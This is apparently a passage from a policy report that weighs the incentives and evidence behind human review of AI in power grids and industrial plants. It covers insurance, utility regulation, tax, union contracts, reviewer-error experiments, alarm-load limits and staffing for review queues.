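A court cannot collect more than a company has. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing about $30 billion in potential wildfire liabilities. Liability can also distort decisions when it covers only some kinds of harm. California can hold a utility liable for fires that its equipment causes even if the utility was not negligent. In October 2019, PG&E cut power to more than 700,000 customers to prevent fires, and the state's Supreme Court later blocked a lawsuit over the shutoffs. The shutoffs may well have been justified, but a utility that pays for fires and not for blackouts has a reason to cut power too often, whether an operator or an AI makes the decision.

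### What insurers reward

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to check whether the operators are competent. It could charge less for a control room that performs well in tests, or make cover conditional on human review. In 2025 and 2026, though, many insurers seemed more interested in avoiding AI risks altogether.

In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording much of the insurance industry uses, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. It removes cover for loss "arising out of generative artificial intelligence", according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026). One person quoted in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the insurance agents' association Big “I”, expected 95% of insurers to adopt such exclusions immediately. The insurer Berkley introduced a much broader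 exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. Its wording, given in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, extends even to a regulator's demand that the insured company monitor its AI.

These exclusions depend on the kind of technology a company uses, and generally not on how well people supervise it. The Verisk wording could remove cover for errors by a document assistant that staff check carefully, yet leave cover in place for the agents at a gas plant like Fadhili, which run equipment but don't generate text. An exclusion makes the company bear more of the loss, which gives a solvent company a stronger reason to prevent accidents. But if the company can't pay, its victims lose the compensation insurance would have provided.

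Insurance exclusions may also make it harder to tell good oversight from bad. Bauer argues that a supplier can prove its people can take over from the AI by promising to pay heavily if they fail, since a supplier without capable people could not afford the promise. Insurance helps back such promises, so fewer are credible without it. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has yet treated preserving human capability as a reason to enforce such a penalty.

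Some insurers may instead cover AI risks for an extra premium, according to a lawyer in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Munich Re and Armilla already sell cover for generative AI. *Insurers start excluding AI risk in some policies*, from an insurance agency, tells clients to expect more detailed questions about AI at renewal and advises them to require human review. Such questions are a weak test of oversight, because a company can truthfully report that a person signs off on every output even if that person reads none of them.

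The American nuclear industry has a stronger system. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced people to each plant to watch crews at work and rates the plant's performance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the plants' owners, has required its members to belong to INPO and has used the ratings in setting premiums. A poorly run control room can therefore raise its owner's premiums even if there is no accident.

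Other industries could not easily copy this. The owners insure one another, and if an accident exceeded one plant's liability insurance, federal law could require the owners of all other reactors to contribute more than $100 million per reactor. Each owner therefore has a reason to care how its competitors train their operators. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, which encourages frankness but prevents outsiders from checking them. The effect of the premiums is hard to separate from the effects of federal inspections and pressure from other owners. Federal law also caps the industry's total liability at roughly $16 billion per accident, so premiums don't reflect the full cost of the worst accidents.

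### Utility rates

A regulated utility earns most of its profit from capital. The state commission usually lets it earn a return on its investment in equipment, but lets it recover operating expenses, including wages and training, only at cost. In *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962), the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that if the allowed return exceeds the cost of raising money, the utility will use too much capital and too little labour.

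Suppose raising money costs a utility 6% a year and the commission allows it 8%. If it spends $10 million on an automated control system, it earns $200,000 above its costs in the first year, and less each year as the system depreciates. If it spends $10 million on operators, it merely gets the money back. Averch and Johnson's formula expresses this as a discount on capital. The company behaves as though money cost it

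*r* − λ(*s* − *r*)/(1 − λ),

where *r* is the actual cost, *s* is the allowed return, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the limit on profit affects the company's choices. With λ = 0.5, money that costs 6% is treated as if it cost 4%.

Commissions also give utilities a reason to cut staff between rate reviews. If rates include $1 million a year for training and the utility spends only $600,000, it normally keeps the other $400,000 each year until the commission next resets rates.

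Economists tested the theory on power companies in the 1970s and got conflicting results. It also applies less clearly to AI than to turbines, because a utility that rents AI software by subscription usually counts the fee as an operating expense and earns no return on it. Some commissions have let utilities treat cloud software as capital, partly to remove a bias towards owning computers. Treating AI subscriptions the same way would make them more profitable for the utility than the staff who check them.

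A commission could pay for operator training through a one-way balancing account. The utility would collect a set amount from customers, spend it only on training, and refund whatever it didn't spend. California's regulator has used such accounts for other work, such as trimming trees near power lines. Britain's energy regulator goes further and treats a fixed share of a network company's total spending as capital, whether the money buys equipment or pays staff, so the company has less reason to favour one over the other.

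Neither arrangement ensures that the training works. A utility could spend the whole account on slide presentations. A commission could add a bonus for good results, for example $300,000 a year if operators rejected most of the harmful proposals in an independently run simulator test. Customers would pay for it, as they would have paid for the regulator's work under SB 1011. The test would have to be one that the utility could not learn to pass without becoming safer.

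### Taxes on labour and equipment

The tax system also affects whether a company employs people or buys machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective US tax rate was 25.5–33.5% on labour, compared with about 10% on equipment and software in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. Companies can deduct both wages and equipment from their taxable profits, but work also bears payroll and income taxes, while generous depreciation rules greatly reduce the tax on the return from equipment.

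Suppose a worker would do a job for $70 after tax, and the owners of a machine need $80 after tax to supply it for the same job. With a 30% tax on labour and a 5% tax on equipment, the worker costs the company $100 and the machine about $84. The company chooses the machine, even though it uses more resources.

The gap probably widened in 2025. Under the 2017 reform, companies could at first deduct the full cost of most equipment immediately, but that share had fallen to 40% by the start of 2025. A tax law signed that July permanently restored the full deduction for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. It also restored immediate deductions for domestic research, including software development. Regulated electricity, gas and water utilities generally can't claim the immediate equipment deduction, so it matters more for chemical plants and railroads than for grid companies.

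Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo suggest lower taxes on labour and, if broader reform isn't possible, a tax on automation. Either would encourage employment in general, which is too blunt a way to improve oversight. A lower payroll tax would help a company keep its accountants as much as its operators, and an automation tax might fall on a device that stops a train before a collision. A tax credit for simulator training would be better targeted but, as with a training account, companies could use it for training that taught operators little.

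### Purchase contracts

A government that buys or runs AI can require good oversight through its contracts without passing a law for everyone. In April 2025, the White House budget office set minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, which includes AI for safety-critical functions of dams and electrical grids. Agencies must test the system before use, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. This matters for infrastructure because federal agencies run many dams and some large transmission networks. A companion memo covers how agencies buy AI.

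An agency could make part of the supplier's payment depend on whether trained operators catch errors in a trial. The supplier would then have a reason to improve the screen, which the operators can't do. But an agency's senior AI official can waive the minimum practices, and the rules don't cover private utilities. A small water company has little bargaining power with a large software supplier, although several could buy together and insist on the same terms.

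### Union contracts

Workers can negotiate limits on automation directly. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. In February 2025 its members ratified a six-year contract that keeps the ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, which the previous contract had defined as "devoid of human interaction". Employers may introduce semi-automated cranes, which do part of the lifting automatically, but reportedly must add at least one union job for each new crane.

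That protects jobs more clearly than it protects safety. A rule of one worker per crane doesn't ensure that the worker can see the load well or stop the crane in time. In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union instead accepted new machinery in return for a fund that supported workers' incomes and early retirement. The workers shared the gains, but the agreement didn't assign anyone to supervise the machines.

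A power company and its union could negotiate terms more useful for oversight, such as a limit on how many AI proposals an operator handles per hour, paid simulator time, and protection for anyone who rejects a proposal in good faith. Unions can enforce such terms better than a distant regulator, because their members notice when a shift is too busy and can file a grievance. But a contract covers only unionised workplaces, and a union may trade review time for higher pay without asking the people who live near the plant.

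## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Guaranteed review time and training budgets are worth paying for only if reviewers catch errors that would otherwise do harm and leave the AI's correct proposals alone. The second condition gets much less attention in the debate over review mandates. Most experiments on whether reviewers do either come from clinics and laboratories, and very few involve people who run plants or power grids.

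### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI system makes wrong proposals at a rate *e*. A reviewer catches a share *d* of the wrong proposals and mistakenly overrides a share *f* of the correct ones. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The term *e*(1 − *d*) counts the errors that the reviewer misses, and (1 − *e*)*f* counts the new errors that the reviewer introduces. The formula assumes that a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with a correct decision. With *d* = 60% and *f* = 0.5%, 10,000 proposals turn out as follows:

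| AI's error rate | Errors the AI makes | Errors the reviewer misses | Correct proposals the reviewer overrides | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 48 | 2.5% |
| 0.83% | 83 | 33 | 50 | 0.83% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 50 | 0.54% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Review halves the errors of the least accurate system but makes errors more than five times as common with the most accurate one, because the reviewer catches 6 mistaken proposals and wrongly changes 50 correct ones. The two effects cancel out when *e* = *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 0.83% here. An operator who approves everything has a *d* and an *f* of zero and leaves the error rate unchanged.

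The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true of infrastructure. If an operator wrongly refuses a good switching proposal, a line may stay overloaded for a few more minutes, whereas approving a bad one could black out a city. In the bottom row, review is still worthwhile if a bad action does more than about eight times as much harm as a wrong refusal (50 divided by 6). But in the 2003 blackout, the harmful mistake was failing to cut load in time, so an operator who rejected a correct proposal to cut it could have done as much damage as one who approved a bad switch.

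An experiment therefore has to measure both *d* and *f*. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about tests for people who work with AI. Someone who rejected everything would get full marks on a test that counts only the errors people catch.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with 0.2 conventionally considered small and 0.5 moderate. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64)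 but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding people made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same kind of screen and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

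| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time about both birds and hotel reviews. With human involvement, the error rate fell to 10% for birds but rose to 31% for hotel reviews. The fall for birds means that people corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes in that task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, this supports Green's objection to having staff check a system that outperforms them.

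Those experiments predate most of today's AI. The same team has since published an update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers and only generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, they did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Newer AI has evidently not solved the problem, though results varied widely between experiments and the average is a poor guide to any particular control room.

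Whether this counts for or against a review mandate depends on what the company would do without one. If it would let the AI act alone, review should be compared with the AI alone, and on average adding people made decisions worse when the AI was more accurate than they were. If it would leave the work to its operators, review should be compared with people alone, and people with AI usually do better. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of success for oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either could alone. The meta-analyses test the third, which is the most demanding. The experiments did not measure how well people take over in an emergency, and a power company might reasonably accept slightly worse average decisions to have someone who can.

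Breast screening is the best large example of people and AI working well together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference small enough to be chance. Interim results had shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

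The trial is strong evidence because it involved real patients rather than volunteers at a screen. But it had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. The AI also did more than give advice, since it sorted the scans by risk, and the riskiest went to two radiologists while most went to one. *AutoAnalysis* likewise found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that comparison doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

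### What people do with wrong advice

Experimenters give people wrong advice on purpose to see how they respond to a particular mistake, which average accuracy doesn't show. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%.

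Intensive care doctors did much better in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 of them in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor chose drug doses for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. The researchers had made the recommended dose dangerously high or low for two of them. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if the system were about to carry them out, or 92% if we include cases in which a doctor asked for a senior opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones.

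These two experiments give usable values for both *d* and *f*. The last column applies the break-even formula to them:

| Reviewers | Wrong advice they corrected or stopped (*d*) | Right advice they departed from (*f*) | Review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care doctors | 83% | 29% | 26% of the time |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 28% |
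| Moderately experienced radiologists | 25% | 19% | 43% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 51% |

These figures overstate the case against review. They look damning because no utility would buy a system that was wrong a quarter of the time. However, a doctor who stops a safe dose usually prescribes another one, which may be equally safe, and two competent radiologists can disagree about how to rate a scan. The proper *f* would count only rejections that made the outcome worse, which neither experiment measured. The *d* for the intensive care doctors is probably also too high, because Festor and colleagues used extreme doses and acknowledge that the doctors might have missed subtler errors more often.

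Reviewers face a harder test when a system breaks down gradually. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, its accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and 0% for the last ten. At the end, the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture to give participants another clue.

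Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because every piece of advice in the last block was wrong, 58% is also the share of errors they overrode. There were only two possible answers, so someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would have scored about 50%. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed.

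In the first block, the AI alone was right 90% of the time, but people using it were right only 81% of the time. They must have rejected between 9% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how many of its errors they caught. So they trusted the AI too little when it worked, although the same people trusted it too much when it failed.

Other experiments found smaller effects of wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI was unsure, and showed them its two most likely answers. This improved their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and made no significant difference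 where it was wrong. In these cases, people would do better overall with AI than alone unless the AI were wrong very often.

Some people instead err by distrusting good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

#### Errors that no single case reveals

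Reviewers can also miss a fault because it appears only across many decisions. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with AI recommendations. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Interviews suggested that some participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so better detection alone might not have helped.

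Bias can also be hard to spot in control rooms, although most errors there concern physics. If an AI kept choosing the same district for power cuts when the grid had to reduce load, each choice could look sensible to the operator who approved it. Someone would have to compare a year's worth of cuts to notice the pattern.

### Experiments in simulated control rooms

Researchers studied automation bias in process control before machine learning was common.

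*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* describes an experiment in which participants ran a simulated process with a diagnostic aid that worked perfectly for several trials. The aid then failed without warning, disappearing for some participants and giving others a wrong diagnosis. Both failures hurt performance, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more. Operators may therefore cope reasonably well when an AI system goes offline but still do badly when it keeps running and gives bad advice. In the second case, a manual fallback helps only if someone realises it is needed.

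Practising with failures helps operators catch errors, but perhaps only the kinds of errors they have practised. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a simulated process with an automatic system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some of them experienced missed alarms during training, and the rest were only told that failures were possible. Those who had experienced missed alarms later checked more carefully for faults that the system hadn't reported, and missed fewer of them. But they were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

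Experiments with newer AI have mostly tested whether it helps operators, not whether operators catch its errors. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues had 47 people, mostly chemical engineering students, deal with faults at a simulated formaldehyde plant. About half had an AI system that diagnosed the problem and recommended specific control settings. Those with the AI reacted faster, followed the expert procedure more closely and had fewer alarms to handle. But the two groups were about equally successful at bringing the plant back to a safe state. When many alarms went off at once, participants with the AI struggled to recover the plant and to follow the AI's recommendations precisely.

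The same paper is inconsistent about how the AI affected situational awareness, meaning people's understanding of what was going on. Its abstract reports an increase, but its analysis reports a decrease. A decrease is the more plausible effect of relying on advice, since participants with the AI spent more time looking at its suggestions and less at the written procedures. More importantly for review, Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommendations as ideal and measured how far each person departed from them. An operator who rightly rejected a recommendation would have counted as making an error, so the experiment can't provide a value for *d*.

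*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger version with 92 participants, which also compared paper and on-screen procedures. People who had paper procedures and alarms ranked by importance rated their procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups. The study reports participants' ratings and leaves their performance for later analysis.

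*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) comes a little closer to answering the question. It tested an AI tool that recommends how to keep a power grid within its limits if a piece of equipment fails. Participants were scored partly on how much they had to adjust the grid, with smaller adjustments counted as better. Those with the tool outperformed the tool alone in 83% of scenarios, so people evidently improved on this AI most of the time. They scored as well as or better than participants without the tool in 57% of scenarios, and worse in the other 43%. But a small adjustment isn't always safe, and the score doesn't show whether people spotted particular mistakes.

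*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier pilot for this kind of work. The pilot had only one participant, but it was meant to try out a method rather than estimate an error rate. None of these experiments measures how often working operators reject a modern AI system's wrong proposals or its correct ones, so legislators have little evidence to go on.

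One result suggests that industrial reviewers might be too sceptical rather than too trusting. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* describes a simulated chemical plant task in which people judged the reactivity of containers with help from a highly reliable aid. They estimated its reliability at about 75%, well below the true figure, and trusted a human adviser more than an AI. Seeing the aid fail lowered their opinion further. A company that shows its operators a series of AI failures to keep them alert might therefore raise *f* along with *d*.

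### Whether people lose the skill

Reviewers who start out better than the machine may not stay better. The study now most often cited on this, Budzyń and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors then used AI in some examinations but not others. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

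If using AI caused that drop, it did so within a few months. That seems a short time to lose a skill, since each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, because they were used to it pointing things out. A lapse of attention would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would harm patients just as much while it lasted.

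Other researchers replied that the study could not establish the cause, because patients and periods were not randomly assigned and other changes at the clinics might explain the result. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The results with AI switched on support this objection. Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of those patients, a smaller share than before they had any AI. Deskilling among unassisted doctors can't easily explain that, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could.

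The study is still a reason for concern because it is some of the only evidence on deskilling from real work rather than a simulation. But the 6 percentage points are not a general measure of how much skill people lose to AI, and they are weak evidence about operators who work with an AI system for ten years. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, which is more practice than an operator at a highly automated plant might get.

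The heart-sound experiment suggests another way reviewers can become less effective, and it took less than a day. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Those first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but the participants became less confident in them as the AI deteriorated. They seem to have taken disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were wrong. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised 96% accuracy contributed to this. An operator could therefore stop overruling the software while still being able to do the work.

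### What made reviewers better or worse

Expertise helped in most of the experiments, but never made people immune to bad advice. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still misread more than half of the scans. The senior and junior intensive care doctors stopped unsafe recommendations at about the same rate. The juniors made up for their inexperience by asking for a second opinion far more often (in 70% of cases against 28%), which someone working a night shift alone in a control room can't do.

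Independent information seems to help reviewers more than being asked to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, laypeople judged whether defendants were guilty, and they were more accurate if they gave their own verdict before seeing the AI's incorrect one. The same approach failed with physicians in the heart-sound experiment, where those who had answered first scored 52% in the final block and the others 65%. One likely reason is that when the AI disagreed with them, the physicians could only replay the recording they had already heard. A grid operator, by contrast, can get new evidence from a separate simulation.

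People don't always use such evidence when they have it. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the intensive care doctors looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more than at safe ones, so they had noticed something odd. But they didn't look any more than usual at the patient's chart, the monitor or the AI's explanations. They apparently recognised an extreme dose from memory. A grid operator could catch a switching proposal that would obviously overload a line in the same way, but probably not one that looks ordinary and depends on a false sensor reading.

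The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference, while in the 2026 update they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. An older experiment cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong. Such explanations lower both *f* and *d* in the formula, which helps when the system is reliable and hurts when it isn't.

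A more radical option is to hide the AI's advice from the person until both have decided. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments is more accurate than letting people see the AI's advice and then decide. This suits diagnoses better than actions, because conflicting actions, such as opening a breaker and leaving it closed, can't be averaged. Control room operators could still treat a disagreement with the AI as a reason to look again.

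Of these factors, feedback has the least direct evidence. Bahner's experiment shows that experiencing a failure changes behaviour in a way that a verbal warning doesn't, but also that the improvement can be narrow. Accountability gives reviewers an incentive to check, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it, along with the task and the design of the screen, among the things that affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts.

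### From the clinic to the control room

The biggest difference between these experiments and a working plant is how often the AI is wrong. The radiologists received wrong advice on 30% of the scans after the trust-building phase, the intensive care doctors in a third of cases, and the physicians in at least a tenth. A company would not connect an AI that was wrong this often to a power grid. If an AI makes a serious mistake once in a thousand proposals, an operator may go weeks without seeing one, and people tend to miss rare targets. *d* is therefore probably lower in a control room than in most of these experiments.

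The real *f* is likely to be lower too, because operators who see hundreds of good proposals in a row will probably come to accept them, and a power-flow calculation gives a clearer answer than a mammogram does. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. If an AI errs once in a thousand proposals and the reviewer catches 60% of its errors, review increases the number of errors when the reviewer wrongly overrides more than about 6 correct proposals in 10,000.

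The balance changes when some errors are much worse than others:

| A missed error is as harmful as | Highest *f* at which review still reduces harm |
|---|---|
| 1 wrong override | 0.06% |
| 10 wrong overrides | 0.6% |
| 100 wrong overrides | 6% |
| 400 wrong overrides | 24% |

If operators departed from correct advice 18–20% of the time, as the radiologists did, review would reduce harm only where a missed error was at least 300 times as bad as a wrong override. That may be true of a switching action that could start a regional blackout, when the operator has a safe alternative, but it is unlikely to be true of routine voltage adjustments. The case for requiring human approval is therefore strongest for the few actions with disastrous and irreversible effects. It weakens as the AI becomes more accurate, unless operators also get better at leaving correct proposals alone.

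These estimates could be too high or too low for industry. Licensed operators train for emergencies and know their own equipment, whereas most participants in the plant simulations were students. But operators may rely on the same system for years, while the experiments lasted hours at most. Nearly all the medical participants could also take as long as they liked. The intensive care doctors had no time limit, and the physicians could replay each heart sound as often as they wanted.

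## Is there time for a person to act?

Unlike the doctors in the experiments on medical AI, people who run power grids and chemical plants often have to act quickly, and some events there are over before anyone could read a warning. The number of decisions also limits review, since an operator who has ten minutes to judge one proposal can't judge fifty in the same ten minutes. A rule that requires human review but ignores either limit will cause delays or careless approvals.

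### From milliseconds to days

When a tree falls on a transmission line, protective relays detect the fault and breakers disconnect the line within about a tenth of a second. A person takes roughly twice that long just to react to a light. If a power station fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall, and automatic controls raise the output of other generators within seconds. An operator can watch this and switch off a faulty controller, but can't approve each adjustment. Operators usually have some minutes to respond to a process alarm or an overloaded line. For maintenance and outage plans they have hours or days, which is enough time to repeat a calculation or consult a colleague.

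| Time available | Example | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protective relays | Set limits beforehand and study the records afterwards |
| Seconds | Frequency control | Watch the system as a whole and switch it off |
| Minutes | Process alarms, overloaded lines | Approve or veto a few actions |
| Hours or days | Maintenance, outage planning | Check each important proposal independently |

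*Resilience Meets Autonomy* proposes a similar scheme. It leaves millisecond balancing to machines, has people supervise steady operation, and recommends human approval for restoring service or reconfiguring a network. In a crisis, people would set the AI's goals and limits.

The paper also recommends forms of oversight for each sector, but its examples are robots, drones and vehicles, so it offers little guidance for control rooms. It also gives too little weight to time. For transport, it recommends supervision in routine operation and human approval or command in emergencies. That works for deciding whether to close a railway after a flood, but when a self-driving car is about to hit someone, there is no time to ask a person. The time available determines which forms of oversight are possible, and the potential harm helps determine which of them is worthwhile. For example, there is plenty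 of time for a person to approve a maintenance schedule, but the potential harm may be too small to justify it.

California's SB 833 would have let agencies drop prior human approval where it substantially disrupted the AI. A better test would be how long the physical process can safely wait. Engineers can estimate that time, and a company can't shorten it by designing its software to run faster.

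### When engineers count on an operator

Safety engineers in the process industries already decide when a person counts as a safeguard. For each hazard, they list the "independent protection layers", safeguards that each work even if the others fail. An operator's response to an alarm can count as one if there is enough time between the alarm and the point when the hazard can no longer be prevented. Companies typically require at least 10–15 minutes if the operator can act from the control room, according to *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a guide by the consultancy The Petro Solutions. They may require considerably longer if someone has to go out to the equipment.

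Even with an hour to act, an operator's response may not fully count as a protection layer. Process Improvement Institute (2026), another consultancy, describes a plant where operators have more than 60 minutes to switch tanks after a low-level alarm. The analysis accepts their response only as a "possible" protection layer, provided that they act quickly enough, and recommends adding the response to a troubleshooting guide.

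The operator also has to be available. A staffing method from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE (2001), is used to check whether the operator could be away from the control room for longer than an unrecoverable accident takes to develop. In a later presentation, HSE (2016) warned that an operator with other demands on their time may not count as an independent safeguard. By that standard, someone who reviews an AI's proposals while also running the plant might not count as one.

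Nuclear designers are more cautious. Under a long-standing convention in Germany and several other countries, automatic systems must be able to handle roughly the first 30 minutes of an accident alone. The crew may act sooner, but the safety case can't depend on them doing so.

Engineers also assume that operators will sometimes fail even when they have enough time. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures* says that a company claiming a failure rate below one in ten for an alarm and its operator together must treat them as a safety-related system and meet formal reliability requirements. The intensive care doctors who reviewed an AI's drug doses stopped 83% of the unsafe ones, so their 17% failure rate would not meet even the one-in-ten level.

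#### How many alarms a person can handle

A British industry guide, EEMUA 191, recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The American standard, ISA-18.2, uses similar benchmarks. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* notes that many hazardous plants would struggle to meet those in EEMUA 191.

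If an AI made 200 proposals in a 12-hour shift, one would arrive every 3.6 minutes, nearly three times the recommended rate for alarms. Proposals probably also take more thought than alarms, because a reviewer may have to judge each one afresh, whereas HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* recommends that every alarm have a defined response.

Explosions at an Australian gas plant in September 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. The plant's operators had been getting 300–400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident, or about 12 a minute. Investigators found that the operators routinely ignored alarms, according to HPOG, an oil and gas industry group. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm* reports that alarms can peak at one a second after a plant disturbance, and that operators then acknowledge them without looking. Operators who get too many approval requests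 from an AI system would probably approve them without looking, too.

A regulator could apply these practices to AI fairly directly. Before a company counted human review as a safeguard, it would have to show how long the operator has for each kind of action and how many requests would arrive in a bad hour.

### How many reviewers a surge needs

Suppose a team receives 60 requests an hour and spends three minutes on each. That makes 180 minutes of work every hour, which fully occupies three people. In practice three are too few, because requests arrive unevenly and the team has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

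The table uses a standard queueing model, with random arrivals and handling times that average three minutes. The last column shows how long a request would wait if it were sent an hour after requests suddenly rose tenfold, to 600 an hour.

| Reviewers | Average wait on a normal day | Wait an hour into the surge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Keeps growing | 9 hours |
| 4 | 1.5 minutes | 6.5 hours |
| 5 | 21 seconds | 5 hours |
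| 6 | 6 seconds | 4 hours |

Six reviewers would answer almost immediately on a normal day, although each would be idle half the time. In the surge, they would fall far behind. Keeping up would take at least 30 reviewers, who would be idle for 90% of a normal day. Three reviewers could keep up with the surge only by spending 18 seconds on each request instead of three minutes, and a rule that requires only their approval would not prevent this.

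When a human in the loop must approve each action, a backlog of reviews may stop the service. A human on the loop can intervene but doesn't have to approve actions, so any that nobody has time to examine take effect anyway.

### The San Francisco power cut

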